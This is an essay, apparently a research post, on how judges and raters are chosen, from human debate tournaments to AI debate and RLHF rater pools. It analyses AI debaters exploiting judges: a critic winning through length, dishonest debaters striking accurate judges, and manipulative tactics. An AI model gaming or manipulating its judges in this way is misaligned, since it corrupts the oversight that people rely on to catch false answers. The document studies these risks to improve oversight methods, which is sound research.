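Coaches and debaters of colour have long complained that plan-based teams, whose members are mostly white, use their ratings to keep the vast majority of Black judges out of their debates. In *Change Gone Come?*, Reid-Brinkley (2025) reviewed the placement of Black judges in elimination rounds at national policy tournaments from 2013 to 2022 and concluded that plan-based teams do exclude Black judges from their preference sheets, and that this significantly limits Black representation in those rounds.

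A team could contribute to this pattern without thinking about race, by avoiding judges who like critiques. To tell whether plan-based teams are responding to race or to a judge's liking for critiques, researchers would have to compare how those teams rate Black judges and other judges with similar voting records. Strikes against jurors present the same difficulty. Under either explanation, Black judges lose influence over which arguments win the most important debates.

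Requiring both teams to rate a judge highly can also increase the effect of a double standard. Suppose a pool has 70 men and 30 women, and each team puts 20 percent of the men but only 10 percent of the women in its top tier. Each top tier then has 14 men and three women, so women are 18 percent of it. If the two teams' ratings are otherwise unrelated, 4 percent of the men and 1 percent of the women will be in both top tiers, and women will make up only 10 percent of that group.

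Strikes alone do much less damage, because they remove only a few people. If each team strikes 5 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women, women are still 28 percent of those who remain.

For *You Just Have To Try* (Rostrum, 2017), the coaches R. Shane Stafford and Sandra Berkowitz counted the women on elimination panels at three large tournaments over one weekend. They found too few almost everywhere except in a form of policy debate that favoured critiques, where women held three of the six judging places in the semifinals and all three in the final. The count was informal, and they had to guess judges' gender from their names.

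Staff at policy tournaments said women were scarce on panels because the staff were looking for three judges whom both teams had put in the top tier. But women were also scarce as judges in Public Forum debate, so mutual preference judging can't be the whole explanation. Public Forum is meant for judges from the general community and usually allows a few strikes without mutual ratings. Stafford and Berkowitz thought that the staff who assign judges weren't paying attention to balance. They proposed accepting a judge from both teams' second or third tier if that would add a woman to the panel. FGCCFL's software already gives a slight preference to judges who add diversity.

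How judges are chosen might also affect who wins. Menick's *In which we meditate on prefs and gender* (2018) describes a tournament in Scarsdale, New York, that allowed strikes but no ratings, and where girls reached the final. The staff suspected that mutual preference judging works against girls. One final is too little evidence to tell, but tournaments could test this by using different judge-selection systems for similar groups of debaters.

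### A $100,000 debate about COVID-19

Tournament debaters often argue for positions they don't hold, but in a debate about the origin of COVID-19, both sides believed what they were arguing and each had staked $100,000. Rootclaim, a project founded by the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, uses probability calculations to answer disputed questions and offers to bet on its conclusions. Wilf argued that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, accepted the bet and argued that people had caught the virus from animals at a market.

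Wilf and Miller advertised for judges on an online forum and soon agreed on two, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, a blogger's account of the debate. Will van Treuren was a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology. Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician who had worked on mathematical virology. The debaters paid them $5,000 each for about 100 hours of work. In each of three sessions, both sides presented their arguments and then spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other.

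Both judges decided for Miller, and he won the $100,000. Under Rootclaim's standard rules, the judges vote without consulting each other. The winner takes the money only if both judges agree. Otherwise, the two sides split it, after expenses.

Miller had expected a smart, unbiased judge to have an 80 percent chance of siding with him. If the judges voted independently, he had a 64 percent chance of winning, a 32 percent chance of a split and a 4 percent chance of losing his stake. If they always voted the same way, his risk of losing would have been 20 percent. Requiring agreement can also make verdicts more reliable. If each judge is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a unanimous verdict is right 94 percent of the time, but about a third of debates end without one.

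### Why the loser rejected the verdict

Wilf still believes that the virus leaked from a laboratory. He respects the judges and appreciates their work, but thinks they made mistakes.

One of Wilf's objections is to how the judges compared the two sides' numbers. Miller estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a leaked virus would cause its first known outbreak at the market, without allowing for errors in his own argument. Wilf said he could have given a one in a million chance that one unusual feature of the virus evolved naturally, but he used 1 in 20 to allow for such errors. He believes the judges took both figures at face value and so found Miller's evidence stronger. The judges deny basing their verdict only on calculations of this kind.

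Wilf also thought that Miller's skill as a debater could have outweighed the evidence. Miller seemed to remember every study and had slides ready for almost every challenge. Wilf had hoped that the judges would look past these smaller disputes to the larger picture. He now wants written debates with regular feedback from the judges, so that he can respond to their reasoning before they vote. These complaints are about the format, and striking different judges would not have resolved them.

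Wilf may have respected the judges partly because he helped choose them, but nobody knows how he would have reacted to judges he had no part in choosing. His paying the $100,000 doesn't show that he accepted the verdict either, because both sides had put their money in escrow before the debate.

There is also no agreed answer to check the verdict against. The two judges, the blogger and another viewer each made their own calculation, and their results differed by a factor of 50, roughly the difference between thinking something 88 percent likely and 12 percent likely. But all four leaned heavily towards a natural origin, so any two would have reached the same verdict. They also all watched the same debate, so if Miller's skill misled one of them, it may have misled the rest. Miller's own figure was far more extreme, but Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*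 later explained that he had meant it as mockery.

### When the two sides cannot agree on a judge

Wilf had much more trouble arranging a debate with Steve Kirsch, a multimillionaire opponent of COVID vaccines. Kirsch had offered a similar bet and Wilf had accepted, but when Astral Codex Ten wrote about the Miller debate, they had been stuck on choosing judges for a year. Each may have sincerely doubted the other's candidates, or one of them may not have wanted to be judged at all. An outsider can't easily tell which, because a party with an unlimited veto never has to give a reason.

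Agreement is hard even when both sides are honest about their interests. Suppose Kirsch and Wilf both expect a certain judge to side with Kirsch 60 percent of the time. If the stakes are equal, Wilf should refuse her, just as Kirsch should if they both expect 40 percent. They will both accept her only if they think the chances are even or if each thinks he is more likely to win. Miller and Wilf probably found it easier to agree quickly because each was confident of winning. If a developer and a critic both know that a model has a serious flaw, they can't both be confident, and the developer would have reason to reject any judge likely to find the flaw.

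Who gains from a deadlock over the judge depends on whether the developer may release the model before a verdict. If it may, it gains time with every candidate it rejects. If it must wait, the critic can block the release by rejecting candidates.

Rootclaim offers an alternative that limits the veto. The two sides agree on a consulting firm and on the judges' qualifications, such as experience in a certain field. The firm picks the judges without interference, and each side may strike one. If the firm names four people, at least two remain. Neither side can reject everyone, but a side that wants to delay can still refuse to agree on the firm or the qualifications. A developer and its critics could avoid this by settling both before a particular dispute arises.

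The National Debate Tournament, a college championship, has a rule for elimination rounds that always produces a panel. Both coaches receive the same list of 11 judges, and each must approve at least eight. If each coach rejects three judges and none of their choices overlap, five remain. If they reject the same three, eight remain, and the director removes one to leave an odd number. When each side can reject k of the n people on a list, at least n − 2k remain, so the organisers can guarantee a panel of any size by making the list long enough.

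## Would strike rights help an AI debate reach the truth?

Unlike college tournaments, AI debate experiments usually use questions with known answers, so researchers can measure how often judges are right. These experiments have not yet let AI debaters strike judges, but they show how accurate judges are and what misleads them, and the likely effect of strikes depends on both.

### Judges with opposite beliefs

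In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps people judge claims about COVID-19 when they already hold strong views. From 650 candidates on the recruitment site Prolific, they selected 34 people who shared the mainstream scientific view of COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. A typical claim was that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical ones at blocking airborne bacteria and viruses. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles.

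Each judge first marked a claim true or false. In the debates, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In the comparison format, called consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned answer that was right about half the time. After either format, the judge decided again.

| Correct judgments | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
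|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, about half of which was because consultancy made them less accurate. For sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* added human judges on climate claims, and debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percent across the two subjects.

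A party with strikes might well have used them on the sceptics. But sceptics were only 2 points less accurate than the other judges after a debate, so removing all of them would have raised the pool's accuracy from 70.1 to 71.1 percent. Beliefs are among the easiest things to discover by vetting, but here they were a weak predictor of who was a good judge overall.

Strike rights could still matter for a particular claim. If sceptics were right on 88 percent of the claims that suited their views and 50 percent of the rest, they would average 69 percent over an even mix. A debater attacking a true claim that didn't suit the sceptics' views would want to keep them as judges, and its opponent would want to strike them.

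Rahman and colleagues also built AI judges from GPT-4o, giving each the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human judges. After debates in which the debaters knew the judge's persona, these judges were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.8 percent for GPT-4o without a persona. When the debaters didn't know the persona, accuracy was 77.3 percent, so knowing it gave the wrong side no visible advantage. However, nobody had trained these debaters to win, and a trained debater might use that knowledge more effectively.

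The personas predicted individual people's verdicts poorly. After a debate, an AI judge with a person's profile reached the same verdict as that person 66 percent of the time, slightly less often than an AI judge with no profile. A party that planned its strikes by simulating each candidate would mispredict about one verdict in three.

### Human and AI judges since 2024

In earlier experiments, the researchers chose all the judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had AI debaters argue over a question about a science-fiction story that the debaters could read but the judges could not. They ran the human part of the study with the company Pareto. Human judges outperformed AI judges in every format and reached up to 88 percent accuracy.

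Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models in place of human judges. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was little better than having the judge answer alone.

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported 507 judgments by people recruited through Prolific, on scientific and technical topics that few of them knew much about. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

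Some of the AI judges had instructions to hold a true or false belief about the topic, and these instructions affected their verdicts far more than the debate did. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, those told to hold true beliefs were right 93 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 8 percent for those told to hold false beliefs. A party that controlled the strikes in such a pool could therefore nearly determine the verdict.

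In other pools, it hardly matters which judges are struck. *SLMJury* (2026) compared all ten panels of three that could be formed from five strong AI judges. If each side struck one judge, one of these panels would remain. The best panel was right 89.6 percent of the time and the worst 88.8 percent, because the judges mostly made the same mistakes.

### When strikes help and when they hurt

Suppose five judges would pick the right answer in a certain debate with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.3. One debater argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and each can strike two judges. The dishonest debater strikes the judges at 0.9 and 0.8, the honest debater strikes those at 0.55 and 0.3, and the judge at 0.7 remains. A judge drawn at random from all five would be right 65 percent of the time, so strikes raise the chance of a right answer by five percentage points.

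If the probabilities are instead 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5, strikes leave the judge who is right 60 percent of the time, ten percentage points below the 70 percent expected from a random draw.

Strikes leave the median judge, so they work better than a random draw when a few very bad judges pull the average below the median, and worse when a few excellent judges pull the average above it. If a developer recruits a handful of experts and fills the rest of the list with ordinary people, strikes therefore do worse than a random draw.

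Knowing the judges can matter more than the shape of the pool. If only the dishonest side knows the judges in the first pool, it strikes the best two and the honest side strikes at random. Each of the other three is then equally likely to decide the verdict, and they average 52 percent. Brokerage firms had this information advantage over their customers in arbitration.

| How the verdict is reached | First pool | Second pool |
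|---|---|---|
| One judge, drawn at random | 65% | 70% |
| Two strikes each, both sides know the judges | 70% | 60% |
| Two strikes each, only the dishonest side knows them | 52% | 55% |
| Two strikes each, only the honest side knows them | 80% | 82% |
| All five vote, mistakes independent | 79% | 86% |
| All five vote, mistakes overlap completely | 70% | 60% |

For training, the gap between the rewards for honesty and dishonesty matters as well as the verdicts. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes scoring methods such as debate by how much they favour truth-telling over deception. With a random judge from the first pool, the honest side wins 65 percent of debates and the dishonest side 35 percent, a gap of 30 points. The gap grows to 40 points when both sides strike well, but shrinks to about 3 when only the dishonest side does, which would give a debater in training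 almost no reason to be honest.

The last two rows of the table show an alternative to strikes, a majority vote of all five judges. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the majority is right more often than the one judge left after well-informed strikes. If their mistakes overlap completely, so that a weaker judge is right only when every better judge is too, the majority is right exactly when the median judge is, which makes the vote as accurate as well-informed strikes. The vote also doesn't require either side to know anything about the judges.

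When groups of human judges voted in Carro and colleagues' experiments, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Having the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

Among AI judges, discussion helped only when the panel was diverse. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18 percent of the time. On panels that mixed models and personas, those rates were 19 and 26 percent, respectively. This is another reason to be cautious about strikes on panels that deliberate, since strikes can leave panels of judges who think alike.

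### Can strikes reveal who is lying?

In the example, only the dishonest side wants to remove the judges at 0.9 and 0.8, so a developer who knew how good the judges were could tell from the strikes which side was lying. But that developer could simply appoint the best judge, so strikes are useful when the debaters know something about the judges that the developer doesn't.

The developer may be able to find out later how accurate the struck judges are, for instance by testing them on other questions. A dishonest debater that expects this must either leave good judges on the list or risk exposing its dishonesty by striking them. If it imitates the honest side and strikes the judges who are right 55 and 30 percent of the time, three judges remain, and a randomly chosen one is right 80 percent of the time.

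A single strike would prove little, because a judge who is good in general may be weak on the subject being debated. A model that kept striking good judges when assigned the wrong answer would be easier to catch over hundreds of debates. I don't know of anyone who has tried this.

All of this assumes that one side is right. In a LessWrong post about debates over programming problems, Elasky and Nakasako looked at cases where both debaters had produced wrong solutions. An AI judge reached the right verdict 62 percent of the time under consultancy but only 11 percent under debate. They attribute this to two confident opponents answering each other's objections, which gives the impression that one of them must be right. If both debaters are penalized when a judge finds them both wrong, both have a reason to strike any judge likely to do so, and only the neutral authority would want to keep that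 judge.

### Would two copies of a model know the judges equally well?

Debate researchers often use the same model for both sides, as Rahman et al. and Carro et al. did. The two copies start with the same knowledge, and the developer can give both the same records of each judge's past verdicts. On this view, the 52 percent case should not arise.

Training a single model to play both sides may not keep strikes balanced. In the mathematics experiment at Google DeepMind described earlier, Kenton and colleagues trained one model as both solver and critic. In early runs, the critic's objections grew much longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. Both players had the same weights, but the critic's role let it exploit the judge's preference more than the solver could. The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques to 150 words. Strikes could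 become unbalanced in the same way if, for example, the critic's training taught it more about which judges are easy to impress.

Two copies may also reach different conclusions because they reason separately. If chance decides which side understands the judges in a given debate, accuracy in the first pool averages 66 percent, compared with 70 percent when both sides understand them. In the second pool it averages 68 percent, which is better than the 60 percent when both sides understand them.

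The debaters' shared beliefs about the judges may also be wrong. Copies of a model are likely to have the same misconceptions about people, such as overrating judges who write long explanations. If their beliefs are unrelated to what the judges are actually like, using strikes is no different from removing judges at random. That is harmless in itself, but it means that equal knowledge protects the honest side without necessarily improving the verdict.

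I suspect two copies of a model would be much better matched than the parties in most human disputes, but I think a developer should measure this instead of assuming it. It could have each copy predict the verdicts of the same judges, once as the honest side and once as the dishonest side, and compare the scores.

### Predicting judges or persuading them

Training rewards a debater for winning, whether it wins through a good argument or a well-chosen judge. In the first pool, an honest debater facing a well-informed opponent raises its chance of winning from 52 to 70 percent by learning to strike well. That 18-point gain comes from invented numbers, but it is larger than the measured gains in human accuracy from debate, which were 7 points for Rahman and colleagues and 16 for Carro and colleagues. If strikes matter this much, training could produce models that are expert at judging how gullible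 people are, a skill that a safety method should not encourage.

The reply is that debaters already learn about their judges. The critic model at Google DeepMind learned that the judge favoured length, even though it could not strike judges. A debater that cannot remove a sceptical judge has more reason to work out what will persuade her, and it may learn tactics that are just as manipulative. Strikes would still give the model another use for what it learns about judges, and a stronger incentive to learn it.

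The developer can remove much of that incentive by rewarding debaters for doing better than usual in front of a given judge. Suppose a judge accepts 70 percent of the claims she hears. The debater defending a claim could then gain 0.3 points for a win and lose 0.7 for a loss. With a judge who accepts 40 percent, the debater would gain 0.6 for a win and lose 0.4 for a loss. Both average out to zero, so the defender gains nothing by getting the friendlier judge, but still gains by arguing well in front of either. The method needs a long record for each judge, so it suits AI judges better than people who decide only a few debates.

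Another option is to have a separate program choose the strikes and never train it on which debater won. It would strike less skilfully, but training would not reward the debaters for getting better at striking.

### Testing judges on known answers

A developer could test candidate judges on questions with known answers instead of letting debaters remove judges. Suppose the five judges in the first pool each take a 20-question test and need 12 right answers to pass. If they are as accurate on the test as in the debate, the judges with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 almost always pass. The judge at 0.7 passes 89 percent of the time, the one at 0.55 passes 41 percent of the time, and the one at 0.3 almost never passes. A judge drawn at random from those who pass is right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent after strikes.

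Adding strikes after the test would do little, because the test has already removed the bad judges, and removing them was the main argument for strikes in this pool. If the judges at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 pass and each side strikes one, the judge at 0.8 remains. A random draw from the three would also average 0.8.

A test can separate good judges from bad ones only if it is long enough. The judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment decided about nine debates each. A judge who is right 70 percent of the time has a more than one in four chance of getting five or fewer of nine debates right. Measuring one judge's accuracy to within about 5 points (one standard error) takes about 84 debates, or more than 15 hours at that experiment's average of 11 minutes per task. Carro and colleagues had each person judge only one debate, which prevents one debate from affecting the next but can't show how individuals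 differ.

A judge may do well on ordinary questions and still be fooled by a skilled liar, so the test should include debates in which one side argues for a wrong answer as persuasively as it can.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built debates that could serve as a model, using detective puzzles with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use a manipulative tactic, such as needless jargon, a logical fallacy or sheer length. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

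Some participants resisted manipulation better than others. When asked after giving their verdicts, 30 percent correctly identified the manipulated side. They had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. A dishonest debater would want to strike these people, and a developer would want to recruit them. But some may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it. It is unknown whether the same people would resist manipulation in a second debate, and a test would have to establish this.

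Some of the largest effects came from the format rather than from differences between judges. Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41 percent when it spoke second. Neither strikes nor tests would remove this effect. Letting half the judges hear the sides in reverse order would at least stop the speaking order from favouring one side.

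Extra help can also make up for a judge's weakness. When Kenton and colleagues replaced their AI judge with a weaker one, training went wrong faster, but adding another round of debate compensated.

The deeper problem with testing judges on questions with known answers is that developers most want to use debate where nobody knows the answer. A judge who does well on detective puzzles may be bad at judging whether a model's research plan is safe. The debaters might predict her weakness on that subject better than any available test, in which case strikes could still help.

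### Rejecting questions instead of judges

Strikes and tests both fail when every available judge would make the same mistake. *Dodging systematic human errors* (2025) proposes rejecting questions that people get wrong instead of rejecting judges.

Debate makes even a few such errors dangerous. Suppose any of ten questions could settle a dispute, and people reliably answer eight of them correctly and two incorrectly. A judge asked one at random would be right 80 percent of the time. But a dishonest debater that can steer the argument will choose one of the two questions people get wrong and win every time. Replacing the judge won't help if the new judge makes the same errors.

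If each side can reject three questions, the honest side removes the two bad ones, the dishonest side removes three good ones, and five good questions remain. Any allowance from two to seven rejections per side also leaves only good questions, because the honest side can remove both bad ones and the dishonest side cannot remove all eight good ones.

The advantage disappears on subjects where people are usually wrong. Suppose they misjudge six of the ten questions and each side can reject five. The dishonest side removes the four questions people judge correctly, while the honest side can remove only five of the six they misjudge, so the remaining question is one they get wrong. The developer would then do better to leave the dispute undecided than to accept a verdict.

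Rejecting questions also requires the honest side to recognise where people go wrong, much as striking judges requires it to know who is gullible. Recognising common errors may be easier, because they show up when many people answer the same question. A developer can pool those answers and give both debaters the results. An individual judge's weaknesses show up only in her own record, which may contain just nine debates.

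The two rights also differ in what a dishonest debater can gain. Striking an expert judge removes the one person who might have understood the honest side's argument. Striking a good question harms the honest side less if several others lead to the same answer. But if only one question can settle the matter, a debater who strikes it can prevent a verdict, and the developer would have to decide in advance what happens to the disputed answer.

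## Would strikes make human feedback fairer than quotas or random draws?

A debate or a trial has only a few judges, so striking one can change the verdict. Human feedback consists of many small judgments by hundreds or thousands of raters, and the developer trains one model on all of them. A person struck from one jury can still serve on another, but a rater whom a campaign strikes from the whole pool loses all influence over what the model learns.

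Suppose 800 of 1,000 raters hold the majority view on abortion, 200 hold the minority view, and each side's campaign strikes 100 raters from the other side. The minority's share of the pool falls from 20 to 12.5 percent. With 200 strikes each, it falls to zero. If opinions fall along a spectrum, strikes remove raters at both ends, and the model is trained without their objections.

The campaigns could strike raters from one item at a time, but that would be slow. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a data set in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity, with five people rating each comment. If two campaigns each struck one rater per comment, they would make about 215,000 decisions, which would take about 600 hours at ten seconds each.

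### One seat in three

Suppose a fifth of the pool holds a minority view and three randomly drawn raters judge each comparison. All three come from the majority 51 percent of the time (0.8³), so 49 percent of panels include at least one minority rater.

Suppose the developer draws five people and each side strikes one, leaving a panel of three. The majority's campaign strikes a minority rater whenever it can, and the minority's campaign strikes a majority rater. A minority rater then gets a seat only if the draw included at least two, which has a 26 percent chance of happening. Reserving a seat for the minority raises the chance of having a minority rater on the panel to 100 percent.

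| How the three raters are chosen | At least one minority rater | Minority's share of all seats | Minority holds two or more seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 49% | 20% | 10% |
| Five drawn, one strike each | 26% | 11% | 6% |
| One seat reserved, two for the majority | 100% | 33% | 0% |

A reserved seat on every three-person panel gives a fifth of the population a third of the ratings. The developer could correct this by reserving a seat on only three in five panels. A more serious problem arises if the developer records only each panel's majority verdict, because a single minority rater can never outvote the other two. Reserved seats are useful only if the developer keeps every individual rating.

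Even then, the minority's ratings matter most when the majority is divided. Suppose majority raters prefer answer A by 60 to 40 and all minority raters prefer B. With random panels, B wins 52 to 48. After strikes, the minority supplies only 11 percent of the ratings, and A wins by about 53 to 47. With the training formula and penalty used earlier, the model would give B about 33 percent of the time instead of 60 percent.

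### Predicting how each rater would vote

Gordon and colleagues proposed a way to change the make-up of a panel without recruiting new people. A model learns from toxicity ratings how each rater responds to different kinds of comment, partly by using the ratings of people with similar backgrounds. The user then sets the make-up of a jury, for instance six women and six men. The system draws raters who fit, predicts each one's score for a new comment and averages the scores. It repeats the draw 100 times and uses the median jury's result.

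On a scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model, which makes one prediction for everyone. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. The error in predicting the average of ten raters fell from 0.41 to 0.27. These figures don't measure whether the raters are right.

A version given only raters' groups, such as race, gender and politics, was off by 0.81. About two thirds of the improvement in predicting individuals therefore came from adding information about each person. Picking raters by group is risky, since two people who fill the same quota may judge very differently.

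Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose a jury each, and analysed 16 of the juries. On average, the share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard model's on 14 percent of comments, typically the more divisive ones. Some of those differences may come from better predictions rather than the new make-up, because the juries differed from the standard model in both.

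The moderators' reasons show why it matters who decides the jury's make-up. Most wanted diversity, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. But three said they considered what they expected a group to find toxic, which is close to choosing jurors for the verdict they would give. A developer with sole control could do the same. If each campaign filled half the seats, the jury might split into two blocs.

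Gordon and colleagues accept that a user could deliberately exclude a relevant group from the jury. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up and letting outsiders test alternatives, so that people can object much as lawyers do under *Batson*. Their software can also find the smallest change in make-up that would reverse a decision. Suppose one group gives a comment an average score of 0.8, another gives it 1.3, and a platform removes comments that score above 1. With six seats for each group, the jury's average is 1.05 and the platform removes the comment. Moving one seat to the first group leaves the average just above 1, but moving two lowers it to 0.97, so the comment stays up.

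The parties can use this to see when a dispute over seats is pointless, but a campaign can also use it to work out exactly how many seats it needs to win. A neutral body should therefore decide how seats are divided for a whole subject before anyone sees the predicted verdicts. Population shares are a reasonable starting point, although a platform used mainly by one community might give that community more seats.

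### Filling quotas by lottery

In stratified sampling, the developer divides the population into groups and draws real raters at random from each in proportion to its size, so a group that makes up a fifth of the population gets 20 of every 100 places. Balancing several traits at once is harder, because the person who fills the last place in an age group may upset the balance for religion. Organisers of citizens' assemblies solve this with a lottery among whole panels.

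Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested a lottery with quotas on a public data set of 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters. They set quotas for seven traits, including ethnicity, religion and education, to match the US adult population. The largest panel that met every quota had 145 members. Many panels of that size were possible, and the lottery chose among them so that the rater least likely to be picked had the highest possible chance of selection.

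They trained one model on a single panel drawn this way. They trained another on everyone's comparisons, weighting each rater by her chance of selection, so a rater with a 30 percent chance counted three times as much as one with a 10 percent chance. GPT-5.2 then compared the models' answers to 3,000 questions, using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. The panel's model beat a model trained on the unweighted pool 61.8 percent of the time, while the weighted model beat that same model only 52.0 percent of the time.

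Demographic balance alone probably doesn't explain the panel's larger lead. Sana and colleagues proved that, averaged over many draws, training on a panel has the same objective as weighting everyone. But they drew only one panel, and its members may have happened to suit the test. The panel's model was also trained on each comparison about ten times as often, because it had a tenth of the data and the same amount of training, though the ranking didn't change when the researchers shortened its training. The smaller gain from weighting may better indicate how much balance helps.

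Also, only 56 of the panel's 145 raters were in the United States. The others matched American proportions for age, religion and so on, but a British Catholic may not judge an answer about abortion the way an American Catholic would.

A balanced pool can still leave too few minority raters on any one item. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings from two groups and tested how well a statistical model could recover the smaller group's opinion. Five ratings per item gave 92 percent accuracy when that group made up 30 percent of raters, but even 15 fell short of that when it made up 10 percent. Making sure that a few members of the group see each item would take fewer ratings than adding random raters.

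### Rewarding agreement across divides

Quotas determine who votes, but the majority can still win every vote. Another approach is to change how votes are counted. The simplest version is max-min agreement, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes as ranking statements by their lowest approval in any group.

In the earlier example of two answers about abortion, max-min agreement picks Y over X because 65 percent of each camp approved of Y, while only 40 percent of one camp approved of X. The relative size of the camps doesn't affect the result, so a campaign gains nothing by using strikes to shrink the other camp. It could still strike the members of a camp who like an answer it opposes.

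The social media platform X uses a more elaborate method for Community Notes, in which volunteers write and rate notes that add context to posts. The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, so nobody has to declare a camp. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain that it predicts each rating by adding a general average, the rater's generosity, the note's helpfulness, and the product of the rater's viewpoint and the note's slant.

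Suppose the general average is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. One note gets 0.9 from the first camp and 0.1 from the second. Its helpfulness is 0.3 and its slant is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1. Another note gets 0.7 from both camps, so its helpfulness is 0.5 and its slant is zero. If four in five raters belong to the first camp, the first note has the higher average rating, 0.74 to 0.70. But the basic rule publishes a note only if its helpfulness is above 0.4, so only the second note appears. (The real algorithm also shrinks its estimates towards zero, which this example ignores.)

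X's Community Notes in effect gives each camp a veto over notes rather than raters, and small groups can abuse it. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. Even when every rater was honest, it usually left more than 40 percent of the helpful notes unpublished. A coordinated group of between 5 and 20 percent of raters could block almost all helpful notes with one slant, while notes with the opposite slant appeared as usual. The group needed fewer members when the other raters were polarised. These results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how raters behave, which nobody can observe directly on X.

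X can choose not to publish anything when the camps disagree. A chatbot usually has to reply, so its developer would need to use the scores to find the least divisive answer, as max-min agreement does.

The algorithm also models only one dimension of disagreement. Suppose a religious minority makes up a tenth of each political camp and finds an answer offensive. If everyone else approves, the answer has 90 percent approval on both sides and appears to be widely accepted. X has kept to one dimension to avoid reading too much into sparse data, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), which adds a second to test whether one is enough. A quota for the religious minority would put its members on the panel, but the developer would have to know in advance that the group mattered.

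Li and colleagues suggested training language models on this kind of score, but warned that it might reward bland notes, or persuasive ones that are wrong. X has since trained a version of its Grok model on what Community Notes raters found helpful. The team that runs the programme reports in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) that a system using this model wrote 52 percent of the notes that raters accepted in June 2026. People still decide which notes appear, but their acceptance can't show whether a note is accurate or merely convincing.

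In an earlier field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters accepted 13 percent of an AI writer's notes and 18 percent of human ones. They rejected 1 percent of the AI's notes and 4 percent of the human ones. Cautious writing could produce this pattern, but the AI's notes also came later and collected fewer ratings, which could produce it too.

### When the majority holds the veto

Many developers remove raters whose answers look statistically unusual, which they usually test by measuring agreement with other raters. These removals therefore work like strikes held by the majority, although no party requests them. Community Notes, for example, ignores raters who match the final verdict on notes less than two thirds of the time.

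If most raters would call 70 percent of a chatbot's answers safe, someone who clicks "safe" every time without reading will agree with them 70 percent of the time. A careful rater from a minority that judges four in ten answers differently will agree only 60 percent of the time. A rule that removes anyone who agrees with the majority less than two-thirds of the time would therefore remove the careful rater and keep the one who doesn't read.

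Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found the same problem in real data. They tested three common filters on two groups in which earlier checks had identified the spammers. Spammers made up 19 of the 123 people rating material for AI safety and 40 of the 207 online workers answering a survey. Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, but the filters work best against random clicking.

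The filters often removed honest dissenters instead of spammers. They did the least damage when they removed fewer than 5 percent of raters. Beyond that, the average rating moved away from the honest raters' average. On the survey, no filter separated spammers from honest workers better than keeping everyone did. Fleisig and colleagues found only two suitable data sets, because researchers rarely save the answers they exclude.

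Filters can also fail when there are many bad raters. In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, the Community Notes filter caught most raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes, until those raters made up about 12 percent of the total. At that point, they had shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer flagged them as unusual.

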